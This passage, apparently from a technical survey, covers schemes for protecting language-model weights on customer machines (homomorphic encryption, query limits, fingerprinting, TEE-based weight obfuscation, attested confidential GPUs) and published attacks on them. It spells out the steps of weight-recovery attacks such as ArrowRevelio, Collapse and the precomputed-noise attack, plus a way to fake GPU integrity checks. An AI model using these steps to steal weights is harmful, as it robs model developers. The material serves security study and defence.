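| You and colleagues | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | Eight RTX 5090s | 15 seconds |

An H100 can read the 16 GB of weights of an unencrypted 8-billion-parameter model in about 5 milliseconds and process a 128-token prompt in roughly one such pass. The single-GPU result of You and colleagues is therefore up to 20,000 times slower than ordinary use. *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates the slowdown at roughly four orders of magnitude, in the middle of the older estimate's range.

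Park and colleagues' method takes about one second to generate each token after the first. By the same calculation, that is closer to a thousand times slower than using the same eight GPUs without encryption. The method reaches this speed partly by encrypting only the private final part of a conversation and processing everything before it unencrypted.

Encrypted inference takes less time on small models. Kun, who works on Google's FHE compiler, ran a three-layer fraud detector in about 2 seconds on one processor core, compared with half a millisecond unencrypted, a slowdown of 4,000 times. He also reports that colleagues ran an encrypted advertising model in about 500 milliseconds on a GPU. The unencrypted model took 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so the factor of 50 understates the slowdown on equal hardware.

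All these figures understate the overhead of OML, because the systems protect the user's prompt but leave the weights readable on the server. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for encrypted neural networks, mentions encrypted weights only as a possible extension. Usually, the server multiplies encrypted data by unencrypted weights. If the weights are encrypted, the first layer's results are encrypted too, so from the second layer on, the host has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes this as requiring substantially more computation. The encrypted weights would also need far more memory than the originals.

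A language model adds a further delay because it needs each token before it can produce the next. Kun says every system he knows of goes back to the holder of the secret key after each token. In OML the owner holds that key and would have to decrypt hundreds of results for a single page of text.

An owner who is online for every token could run the model on their own server, thousands of times faster than under FHE. A hospital that won't show its data to the owner could encrypt the data and keep the key, which is the arrangement these systems were designed for. Kun argues that FHE makes most sense when both the data and the model are sensitive, and that this is one reason to prefer it to shipping the model to a device. In that arrangement, the weights are protected from the customer because they are never delivered. For OML, where the customer holds the model, FHE offers the strongest control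 of any software method but is the least practical for a large model.

### How many answers an owner can sell

Every method so far gives authorized users correct answers, which they can use to train an imitation. Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML scheme can prevent this completely. If a model has a finite number of possible inputs, an attacker with unlimited permissions can ask for all the answers and store them in a table. For other models, the attacker can fit a new model to an ever larger sample of answers.

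Their third theorem concerns attackers with a limited number of answers. It measures a model family's flexibility by its pseudo-dimension $d$, which for a simple linear model equals the number of adjustable parameters. The attacker receives $N$ answers to randomly drawn inputs and picks the model from the family that fits them best. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared error of the copy is at most $\varepsilon$ if

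$$N \;\geq\; C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the owner must keep $N$ below a threshold of this form.

The owner must keep the number of answers below the threshold at which copying succeeds, but this does not make the model safe, because the theorem describes one method of copying and another may need far fewer answers. For a linear model with 1,000 unknown weights and an allowed error of 0.01, the formula gives a threshold of about 10 million answers, ignoring the constant. But each answer is an equation in the 1,000 weights, so an attacker who chooses 1,000 independent inputs can solve for all the weights exactly. A limit of 5 million answers, though below the threshold, would therefore not protect the model.

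A real attacker has other advantages that the theorem leaves out. They can choose the most informative inputs, start from a free model that already has most of the abilities they want, and study the protected program. Several customers can also pool their answers, so a per-customer limit doesn't cap the total. But finding the best-fitting neural network may take more computing power than anyone has, so exceeding the threshold doesn't guarantee success in practice.

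The formula is of little use for large language models. If $d$ were about 8 billion, the number of parameters, and the allowed error were 0.1, the threshold would be around 800 billion answers. No customer is likely to reach that, and a useful imitation of some of the model's abilities would take far fewer answers.

Experiments on commercial models support this concern. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The final layer multiplies a hidden list of numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. For ada, the hidden list has 1,024 entries, so every list of scores is a combination of the matrix's 1,024 columns. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 1,024 complete lists of scores can therefore work out the matrix, up to a change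 of coordinates. The attack did not recover the other layers, which contain most of the weights.

OpenAI's service did not return complete lists of scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct them through many queries. An OML user runs the model locally and gets a complete list with every token, unless the program withholds the scores. A TEE program could withhold them by returning only the chosen text, but a customer could still train an imitation on that text.

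Encryption does not prevent extraction by queries either. *Cerium* excludes model stealing from its threat model because the client receives the model's outputs. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) likewise does not claim to keep its model confidential, and acknowledges that a determined client could extract weights kept on a server. The owner can then only limit the answers and charge for them, watch for unusual use, and reveal as little as possible in each answer.

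### Detecting misuse afterwards

OML 1.0, the version of OML that Cheng and colleagues consider ready for use, is designed to detect and penalize unreported use rather than prevent unauthorized runs. The owner trains the model to give particular responses to a set of secret prompts, called fingerprints, and then releases the weights. Companies that offer the model to the public sign a licence, deposit money as security and promise to report every use. Inspectors send the secret prompts to public services from time to time. If a service gives the secret response and there is no record that the company reported that use, the company loses its deposit.

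If a company fails to report a fraction $\alpha$ of its queries, the chance that $n$ independent tests catch it is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n.$$

A company that hides 5 percent of its use would have a 99.4 percent chance of being caught after 100 tests. Cheng and colleagues put about 1,000 fingerprints into a 7-billion-parameter model with little loss of accuracy. When they inserted no more than 2,000, about half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. If half the tests fail because fine-tuning removed the fingerprints, the chance of catching the company falls to 92 percent.

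The calculation assumes that the company cannot recognise the tests. Each successful test may reveal a fingerprint, which the company can then filter out. Proving ownership without revealing the prompts is an important open problem, according to Cheng and colleagues. An attacker might also remove fingerprints by training a new model on the old one's answers or by averaging several differently marked copies, although some types of fingerprint remained intact after averaging in early tests.

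Fingerprints suit a developer mainly worried about a competitor selling the model openly, since the inspectors can query that competitor's service. They do not work against a thief who uses the weights privately, because the inspectors have no public service to test. The developer also can't claim a deposit from someone who never signed the licence.

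## Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU with a small trusted part

Like phones, many PCs and older servers have a slow TEE next to a fast GPU that is open to the host. GPUs with their own TEE are mostly recent server models. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that running a whole language model in an ordinary TEE can make it up to 50 times slower, and *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 112 times. Researchers have therefore tried to split the work. In weight obfuscation, the GPU does the large multiplications with transformed weights, which gives wrong results, and the TEE, which holds the secret of the transformation, corrects them.

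The split suits transformers, the design behind most language models. By Wang and colleagues' count, multiplying by the weights accounts for about two thirds of the operations. The functions hardest to hand over to the GPU account for less than 8 percent, so the TEE can keep them.

### Hiding the input is easier than hiding the weights

Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, started this line of work but protects the customer's input, not the model. *From Models to Services* (2026) summarises how it works. The TEE adds random numbers $R$ to the input $X$ and sends the sum to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights $W$. The TEE has calculated $RW$ in advance and subtracts it:

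$$(X+R)W - RW = XW.$$

The GPU receives only numbers that look random. The TEE also checks the GPU's work with Freivalds' algorithm, picking a random vector $s$ and comparing $(XW)s$ with $X(Ws)$. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes little computation, and a wrong result almost always fails the comparison.

Slalom can hide an input such as a patient's scan from the cloud company running the model, but the GPU holds $W$ in readable form, so the company can still read the weights.

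The TEE could disguise the weights in the same way, by giving the GPU $W + R$ and subtracting $XR$ from the result. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that this would be secure if $R$ were fully random, but would save no time, because calculating $XR$ takes the TEE as long as calculating $XW$. The TEE can calculate $XR$ quickly only if $R$ has some simple structure, which an attacker can look for.

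Designers have tried several simple disguises. SOTER multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number, and the TEE divides the result by it. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights. ShadowNet combines shuffling and scaling with an added mask. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) describes ShadowNet as an improvement on Slalom that also protects the model. To save work, ShadowNet lets the GPU calculate part of the mask's effect, but Zhou and colleagues note that this also gives the attacker information about the mask.

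For a matrix with $n$ columns, these corrections take roughly $1/n$ as much arithmetic as the multiplication. Even in a small language model, $n$ is 768.

### Why shuffling and scaling fail

Each column of a weight matrix is a list of numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow with a length and a direction. Scaling changes the arrow's length and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction.

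This matters because many private models are public models that a developer has fine-tuned on private data. Fine-tuning usually changes the direction of each column only slightly. ArrowMatch, the attack by Wang and colleagues, undoes the shuffling by pairing each disguised column with the public column closest to it in direction. The attacker then sets the column lengths to match the public model and corrects them by training briefly on answers from the private model. This takes fewer than 1 percent as many answers as there were examples in the private model's original training data.

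A toy matrix with three columns shows how this works.

| Column | Public model | Private model | Scaled | Scaled and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (30, 10, 20) | (30, 11, 20) | (60, 22, 40) | (60, 22, −110) |
| B | (−30, 10, 10) | (−31, 9, 10) | (−31, 9, 10) | (−31, 9, 110) |
| C | (0, −20, 20) | (1, −20, 20) | (3, −60, 60) | (3, −60, −90) |

The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the usual measure of how closely they agree. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each public column has a cosine above 0.999 with its own scaled version and at most 0.22 with the others, so shuffling the scaled columns would not hide which public column each one came from.

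Wang and colleagues tested the ArrowMatch attack against five disguise schemes on versions of BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, which are small by current standards. The stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made without access to the weights. The figure was 1.70 when the weights had no protection, so the disguises gave almost none.

### ArrowCloak adds a shared mask

The same paper proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which turns each arrow before shuffling. The TEE mixes the private columns into a single mask $v = W_{\text{vic}}k$, where $W_{\text{vic}}$ is the private ("victim") matrix and $k$ is a secret list of numbers. It then scales each column and adds a different multiple of the mask:

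$$W_{\text{obf}} = W_{\text{vic}}\,(D + kq^{\top})\,\Pi.$$

$D$ contains the scales, $q$ the multiples of the mask, and $\Pi$ the shuffling.

In the toy matrix, $k$ is (1, 1, 1), so the mask is the sum of the private columns, (0, 0, 50). The scales are 2, 1 and 3, and the multiples are −3, 2 and −3, which gives the last column of the table. ArrowMatch now fails because all three public columns are closest to the disguised version of B, with cosines of 0.32, 0.56 and 0.62.

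The GPU multiplies the input by the disguised matrix and returns $Y_{\text{obf}}$. The TEE recovers the true result with

$$Y_{\text{vic}} = Y_{\text{obf}}\,\Pi^{-1}D^{-1} - (Xv)\,q^{\top}D^{-1}.$$

For the input (1, 2, 1), the GPU's result for column A is 60 + 44 − 110 = −6. The TEE multiplies the same input by the mask, which gives 50. It then subtracts −3 times 50 from the GPU's result and divides by 2 to get 72, the same as 30 + 22 + 20 from the private column. The product with the mask is the TEE's only substantial multiplication, and it serves every column in the matrix. For BERT, it takes about 0.2 percent of the arithmetic needed to do all the protected multiplications in the TEE. On a machine with Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE, the model ran 2.83 times as fast with ArrowCloak as it did entirely inside the TEE.

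### ArrowRevelio removes the mask

Using one mask for the whole matrix creates both the saving and the weakness. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that the columns all turn along the same line, though by different amounts. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, has four steps.

1. It finds the direction in which the disguised columns differ most from one another, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Because the columns contain different multiples of the mask, this is almost exactly the mask's direction.
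2. It removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns.
3. It pairs the remaining parts by direction, as ArrowMatch does, but looks for the best one-to-one pairing of the whole matrix.
4. For each pair, it estimates the scale and the amount of mask, and reverses them.

The mask in the toy matrix affects only the third number, so removing its direction means ignoring that number. Public column A becomes (30, 10) and its disguised version becomes (60, 22). All three correct pairs now have cosines above 0.998, and every wrong pair has a negative cosine. The best fit for A gives a scale of 2.02, from which the attacker reconstructs (29.7, 10.9, 20.0), compared with the private column's (30, 11, 20). The second number is much closer to 11 than to the public model's 10, so the attacker has recovered the fine-tuning and not just the public model.

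With only three columns, the attacker would get a rough estimate of the mask's direction. Liu and colleagues show that, under reasonable conditions, the estimate improves as the matrix gets wider. In the layers they measured from real models, the error was never more than 0.032 degrees.

They tested six combinations of model and task, using the random settings from ArrowCloak's released code.

| Model and task | Columns paired correctly | Private model's score | Copy's score | Agreement |
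|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, recognising images | 99.95% | 92.37 | 90.78 | 94.39% |
| BERT, judging the tone of a text | 100% | 91.63 | 91.86 | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, judging the tone of a text | 100% | 90.83 | 91.06 | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining areas in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61 | 87.58 | 98.35% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, drawing jewellery | 100% | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, drawing emoji | 100% | – | – | – |

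The image generators were harder to copy exactly. Pictures from the copy and the original had a structural similarity of 0.61 for jewellery and 0.85 for emoji, where 1 means identical. Small errors in the weights can grow as the generator refines a picture over many steps.

In ArrowRevelio, the attacker only reads the disguised weights from the GPU's memory and downloads the public model. The attack needs no answers from the private model and no training data. On BERT, the whole attack took 11.5 seconds.

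### The appeal to Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues had also argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography rests. In LWE, the attacker receives a random matrix $A$ and a list

$$b = As + e \pmod{m},$$

where $s$ is secret, $e$ is a list of small random errors, and "mod $m$" means keeping only the remainder after division by $m$. Without the errors, finding $s$ would be simple algebra. With them, nobody knows an efficient method for suitable sizes.

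ArrowCloak's equations can take a similar form. If $\tilde{H}$ stands for the whole secret transformation $(D + kq^{\top})\Pi$, then

$$W_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{obf}}\,\tilde{H}^{-1} + (W_{\text{pre}} - W_{\text{vic}}),$$

where $W_{\text{pre}}$ is the public matrix. The public weights correspond to $b$, the disguised weights to $A$, the inverse of the transformation to $s$, and the changes from fine-tuning to $e$.

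Liu and colleagues found three faults in the argument, the most basic being that it runs in the wrong direction. To show that a scheme is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, a designer must show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues only showed that breaking ArrowCloak can be written to look like LWE. That doesn't make it hard, since an easy equation such as 7 = 2 × 3 + 1 also looks like LWE.

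The conversion to whole numbers is also wrong. LWE needs whole numbers, so the argument multiplies every matrix by a large constant and rounds. This scales the product of two matrices by the square of the constant, but the other terms only by the constant. With a constant of 100, for example, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 becomes 50 × 40 = 20, which is false. Taking remainders does not fix this.

Finally, LWE is hard when $A$ is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it. In ArrowCloak, both depend on the private weights. Wang and colleagues had checked that the changes from fine-tuning looked like random errors on their own, but that check does not show how the changes relate to the rest of the equation.

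A scheme with a faulty proof can still be hard to break, so Liu and colleagues tested whether this one was. BERT passed the checks on its errors in all 73 protected layers, and ArrowRevelio still paired every column correctly. They also built an artificial private model whose changes were truly random, and recovered 99.9 percent of its pairings. According to Liu and colleagues, MOSAIC, a separate proposal (Chiang and colleagues, July 2026), had already identified a flaw in the LWE argument but did not try to recover any weights.

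### What a larger mask costs

A natural repair is to use several masks with different directions. The attacker must then remove all of those directions before comparing columns, and loses any private information that lay along them. In the toy example, the mask covered the third number, so the attacker had to take it entirely from the public model. With a mask of rank $r$, the attacker must do this in $r$ directions.

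Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, where each column has at least 768 numbers. The middle column of the table below compares operation counts, not measured times, for the TEE's correction and for doing all the protected multiplications in the TEE.

| Mask directions | TEE's arithmetic, compared with no GPU | Agreement between copy and private model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.53% |
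| 128 | 25% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.05% |

The attack still worked out the number of masks and paired at least 99.98 percent of the columns every time. The copy stopped being useful only at 512 directions, where its 48 percent agreement was no better than chance on a task with two possible answers. But at that setting the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU. The settings in the middle of the table are also risky because ArrowRevelio uses no training data. An attacker with some labelled examples could start from a copy that agrees 74 percent of the time and train it further.

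### One attack on many disguises

ArrowCloak is one of many such schemes, and until recently attackers took them one at a time. Zhou and colleagues showed in September 2026 that the disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

$$W_{\text{obf}} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi.$$

$S$ changes a small number of individual weights, $L$ is a mask with few directions, and $D$ and $\Pi$ scale and shuffle as before. The paper calls this formula the "security boundary" of these methods, meaning the most general disguise that can be produced by combinations of these operations that take little compute. The term does not imply that the disguise is secure.

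Many schemes change their secret keys regularly so that an attacker cannot study one disguise for long. The Collapse attack exploits this precaution. Each change gives the host another disguised version of the same weights, and Collapse compares at least four of them.

Suppose each mask has two directions and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions. If both groups come from the same 32 private columns, the 64 disguised columns contain only 36 independent directions, 32 from the weights and two from each mask. If five of the private columns differ, there are 41. The attacker swaps columns in and out until the count falls to 36, then matches the columns between the two groups. Once the versions are in the same order, comparing them reveals the masks. The attacker uses the public model only after that, to restore the original order, and finishes by training on labelled examples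 equal to at most 1 percent of the original training set.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Stealing an unprotected model gave an average accuracy of 91.1 percent, and building a copy without access to the weights gave 62.5 percent. Collapse averaged between 90.3 and 90.6 percent against ArrowCloak, LoRO, TransLinkGuard, TSQP (which scales the weights) and NNSplitter (which alters about 0.002 percent of them). These results come from single runs, but they hardly vary between schemes. LoRO's designers had reported that known attacks on it did no better than copying without the weights, and that the model ran only 1.49 times slower than normal.

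Under these conditions, changing the keys more often can make theft easier. Keeping the same disguise forever doesn't prevent theft either, because ArrowRevelio needs only one disguise to work.

Zhou and colleagues propose a repair that mixes the columns with one another, so that each disguised column combines two private ones, and mixes the rows too. No disguised column then points in the direction of any single private column. The mixing matrices are mostly zeros, so the correction takes little compute. With this repair, one BERT block took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

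Against this repair, Collapse averaged 62.2 percent, about the same as copying without the weights. But Zhou and colleagues did not adapt the attack, which was designed to exploit the property the repair removes. They acknowledge this and do not claim general security. Results also varied between models. On one Qwen model, the copy reached 67 percent, compared with 51 percent for copying without the weights.

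GroupCover, an earlier scheme, also mixes columns, but in larger groups. It hides directions better than shuffling does, but Wang and colleagues consider it too much computation for a small TEE. It groups columns by how close they are to one another, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the public model to guess the groups.

### Noise that the TEE prepared in advance

A scheme that disguises the weights must also hide some of the numbers that pass between layers, since a layer's true inputs and outputs reveal its weights. TransLinkGuard therefore, like Slalom, adds noise $m$ to the numbers before they reach the GPU. The TEE later subtracts the noise's effect, $mW$.

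Calculating $mW$ for fresh noise requires another full-size multiplication. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found that with fresh noise, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters took 187 seconds to produce the first token for a 128-token prompt.

A shortcut reduced the wait to 3.6 seconds. The TEE prepares a small set of noise lists $n_1, \dots, n_K$ and their effects in advance, and mixes them with new random coefficients each time:

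$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i n_i, \qquad mW = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,(n_iW).$$

With ten lists, the TEE needs about 0.7 MB per layer instead of 224 MB. But the noise now always lies in the same ten directions, out of 14,336. Saini and colleagues exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker gives the TEE an input of all zeros a little more than ten times. The output is pure noise, and these samples reveal all ten directions.
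2. The attacker builds a filter that removes those directions from anything the TEE sends out.
3. The attacker submits inputs that contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. After filtering, the output shows where the shuffling has moved the 1. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole shuffle, and with it the weights.

Refusing inputs of all zeros would not help, because the difference between two outputs for the same input is also pure noise. Preparing more noise lists only delays the attack in proportion to their number, and a TEE with 128 MB can hold at most 56.

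Recovering one layer's shuffle took 6.2 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one layer took 101 minutes. The finished copy scored the same as the original on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of a TransLinkGuard-like system, not the original software. Their result applies only if the designer takes the shortcut and the attacker can feed chosen numbers into the TEE. ArrowRevelio's attacker only needs to read memory. A customer who controls the machine can do both.

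They used a similar method to break SOTER's check that the GPU computes correctly. SOTER mixes real inputs with test inputs that have known answers, but it builds every test from the same ten prepared inputs. An attacker can compare two batches of traffic to find what the tests have in common, then make the GPU return correct results for the tests and false results for everything else. Nobody can then rely on the model's answers, although the attack doesn't reveal the weights.

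### Newer defences, and who has tested them

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects convolutional layers, which are common in image models and consist of many small filters. The scheme subtracts a secret combination of random filters from each real one, adds decoys and shuffles everything. The TEE then recombines the results. Zheng and colleagues report that known attacks do no better than random guessing.

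The published algorithm has two possible weaknesses, however. It uses the same secret combination for every filter in a layer, so the difference between any two real filters remains unchanged apart from the shuffling. This is close to the shared mask that ArrowRevelio removes. The algorithm also prepares one noise mask in advance for the whole model. If the TEE reuses that mask for every input, an attacker can cancel it by subtracting one disguised input from another.

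*SLIP* (2024) splits each weight matrix into two parts, keeping the more sensitive part on a secure machine and sending the rest to a faster one. It claims provable security and no loss of accuracy. Saini and colleagues list it among the systems that use precomputed masks, but did not attack it. Like other papers in this area, *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, starts from the problem that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow because they call the TEE so often, while the fast ones are insecure.

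TEESlice keeps all private weights in the TEE, so it does not need to disguise them. Zhang, Gong and colleagues had found in *No Privacy Left Outside* that splitting a finished model between TEE and GPU leaks too much. TEESlice instead leaves a publicly downloadable model unchanged on the GPU and trains small private additions that stay in the TEE. However, the TEE and GPU must constantly exchange data, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AegisGuard* that the delay is excessive when the TEE holds every private addition. Their system keeps only the most sensitive additions in the TEE, so the others may reveal private information.

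| Scheme | Attacks by outsiders | Does the attacker need the public base model? |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | ArrowMatch on the weights, precomputed noise attack on the checks | For the weights only |
| TransLinkGuard | ArrowMatch, Collapse, precomputed noise attack on a simulation | Not for the noise attack |
| LoRO, TSQP, NNSplitter | Collapse | Yes |
| ArrowCloak | ArrowRevelio, Collapse | Yes |
| GroupCover | Criticism of how it forms groups | It would help |
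| Repair by Zhou and colleagues | None known | – |
| MirageNet, SLIP, SLIM, MOSAIC | None known | – |

The schemes in the last two rows are not necessarily stronger than the others. ArrowCloak looked sound for about a year, and its designers had tested it against the best attack of the time, which they had developed themselves. MOSAIC at least has a public implementation, cited in *Maverick* (2026), that others can examine.

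### A model with no public relative

Most of these attacks would fail against a model that a developer trained from scratch and never published. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving ArrowRevelio a separately trained GPT-2 model with the same architecture. ArrowRevelio paired only 0.09 percent of the columns correctly, and the copy's accuracy fell to 52 percent on a task with two possible answers.

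Keeping the public model's identity secret is not enough, because the attacker can try each candidate of the right shape and measure how clearly its columns match. The correct GPT-2 model scored 0.80 on this measure and the unrelated one scored 0.01.

So weight obfuscation fails most clearly for developers who fine-tune an open model. They also have less to lose, because the thief could already download most of the model's knowledge. A developer with a secret base model has more to lose and is better protected, but the obfuscation wasn't designed to provide that protection. The noise attack works without a public model, and so do the first two stages of Collapse, which remove the masks and leave only shuffling, scaling and a few altered weights. The host can also save the disguised weights until the developer publishes the base model or somebody finds a better attack.

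## Releasing weights only to attested confidential GPUs

Weight obfuscation is meant for GPUs that the host can read. Nvidia began selling GPUs with their own TEE in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Such a GPU, paired with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, can run the whole model without obfuscation at close to its normal speed. The developer must then ensure that the key that decrypts the weights reaches only a machine with this setup, running software the developer has approved.

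In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a protocol for releasing weights only to attested hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that it is meant for AI companies whose customers insist on running valuable models on the customers' own infrastructure. WCM is still a developer preview, but it is public and covers the whole exchange. Suppose a developer uses it to license a 140 GB model to a hospital, to run on the hospital's own server with Intel processors and an Nvidia B200 GPU.

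### Setting the conditions

The developer encrypts the weights file and writes a manifest that identifies the model and the conditions for unlocking it. According to *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, the manifest lists the measurements of approved serving software and the evidence the hardware must supply. The developer and the custodian, the organisation that runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. The encrypted file can then go to the hospital by any route, because it is useless without the key.

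The broker has to store the identity of the agreed manifest in advance, because valid signatures alone do not make a manifest genuine. The hospital could write a manifest that approves its own software and sign it with its own keys. The developer must run the broker or choose a custodian it trusts, because if the hospital ran the broker, it could give the key to any program.

### Starting and measuring the machine

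The hospital's hypervisor creates the confidential virtual machine and could load altered software into it, so the hardware has to record what it actually loads. With Intel TDX, as Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAL\*M*, a trusted component called the TDX module measures the virtual machine while the hypervisor is creating it. Software that loads later adds to a set of registers, each of which changes according to the rule

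$$R_{\text{new}} = H\big(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{next component})\big),$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash and $\|$ joins two values. Nobody can set a register to a chosen value, so a change to any component, or to their order, leads to a different final result. The virtual machine also keeps a log of what it loaded. The broker can replay the log and check that it ends in the same register values.

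*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* tested this on real hardware, though on a much smaller scale. The researchers ran a public model with 0.6 billion parameters and a private adapter, a small set of additional weights, entirely on the CPU. They put the application and its dependencies into one read-only image. In one test they altered the program but had it report its old name, and in another they changed the settings used at startup. The checks caught both changes before anyone released a key.

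The result depends on the firmware and bootloader measuring correctly, since they run first. The researchers read the bootloader's source code to confirm that it measured the same memory it then booted.

The GPU starts separately and measures its own firmware and settings. The hypervisor chooses which GPU to attach, so the virtual machine must request a signed report to check that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. Nvidia says it fuses the signing key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. Outsiders have had to work out much of the rest, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) tries to reconstruct how Nvidia's system works, from secure boot to attestation. Its researchers reported their security findings to Nvidia.

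### Answering the challenge

The broker sends the virtual machine a random, single-use challenge. The virtual machine creates a transport key, a new public-private key pair for this exchange, and keeps the private key in its protected memory. It then requests reports from the GPU and the processor.

A TDX report has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill as it likes. *Bilateral Protection* fills it with

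$$d = \text{SHA512}\big(p,\, n,\, K,\, s,\, \rho,\, w,\, H(L)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the challenge, $K$ is the connection's public key and $L$ is the startup log. The other entries identify the protocol, the session, the requester's role and the program. The broker knows or receives all these values, so it can calculate $d$ itself and compare.

The processor first gives the report a code that only the same machine can check. The quoting enclave, a small Intel program in its own TEE, checks that code and signs the report with the attestation key. The result is a "quote" that anyone can verify. Chantasantitam and colleagues include the GPU's attestation token among the values that go into the 64-byte field, so one quote covers both the processor and the GPU.

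Including the public key in the report prevents the hospital from obtaining the model key on a computer other than the approved machine. The hospital could set up an approved machine, forward the broker's challenge to it, and return the genuine report over a connection that ends at another computer. But the broker encrypts the model key with the approved machine's public key, which is in the report, so the other computer cannot decrypt it.

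### Checking the certificates

The broker now verifies both reports, compares the measurement with the manifest's list, and checks the certificates for revocation. Each check starts from something the developer accepts without proof.

Secret Network's *Trust Model* describes a verification program that contains Intel's root certificate and fingerprints of AMD's root keys. The program has no equivalent for Nvidia's online service, which checks GPU reports, because Nvidia does not publish the root certificate behind the service's signatures. It instead fetches the signing keys over an ordinary secure web connection, so a developer who uses the program relies on the web's certificate system as well as on Nvidia.

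A genuine machine may also be out of date. The strict policy in *Bilateral Protection* required a platform that Intel's data listed as "UpToDate", but the researchers' rented cloud server came back as "OutOfDate", and they accepted that status to run their experiments. A developer with a paying customer can likewise either wait for the machine's owner to install updates or release the weights to a machine that may have known flaws.

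### Releasing the key and loading the weights

If everything matches, the broker sends the encrypted model key. The virtual machine decrypts it, reads the weights file from the hospital's disk and decrypts the weights in its own memory.

The checks can fail if a program verifies a file on the host's disk, closes it, and then reopens it to load it, because the host can swap the file in between. A doctored file might then attack the loading program from inside the protected machine, where the key is. *Bilateral Protection* avoids this by keeping the verified bytes in memory and loading those. A read-only image that the measurement covers gives the same assurance.

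The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights a second time and places them in a shared buffer, from which the GPU copies and decrypts them. The host can read only ciphertext. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured this route at 11 GB per second on a B300, a newer relative of the B200, compared with 55 GB per second without protection. At those rates, 140 GB would take 12 seconds instead of 2.5. Ordinary loading software was much slower, taking 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that opens several secure channels at once.

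| Step | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|
| Manifest and broker | The custodian, and its own review of the serving software |
| Startup and measurement | Intel's processor and TDX module, and the approved firmware and bootloader |
| GPU report | Nvidia's chip and firmware, and the secrecy of the fused key |
| Processor report | Intel's quoting enclave, and the secrecy of its attestation key |
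| Certificates | The manufacturers' root keys and revocation lists, and Nvidia's online service if the broker uses it |
| Key release | The virtual machine's random numbers, from which it makes the transport key |
| Loading and running | Everything in the virtual machine, including its operating system and GPU driver |

The table leaves out the hospital's administrators, hypervisor and disks because the developer no longer has to trust them, which is the main advantage over every software method. The developer must instead trust Intel, Nvidia and a large amount of software. Even so, two attacks from 2026, Fabricked and Mior, showed that a host's software could sometimes forge attestation reports or redirect connections.

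### What OPAQUE tested

OPAQUE says it ran the WCM exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to Pogorelec. It also says two independent builds of its software development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds help customers confirm that they are running the published source code.

The public materials test much less. The demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder instead of a model key. Siddique describes a run in which the broker released the placeholder to a program with the approved measurement and refused one with a different measurement. The software passes all 91 cases in the accompanying test suite, but the suite uses made-up root certificates for the processor's report and does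 not check the GPU's signatures.

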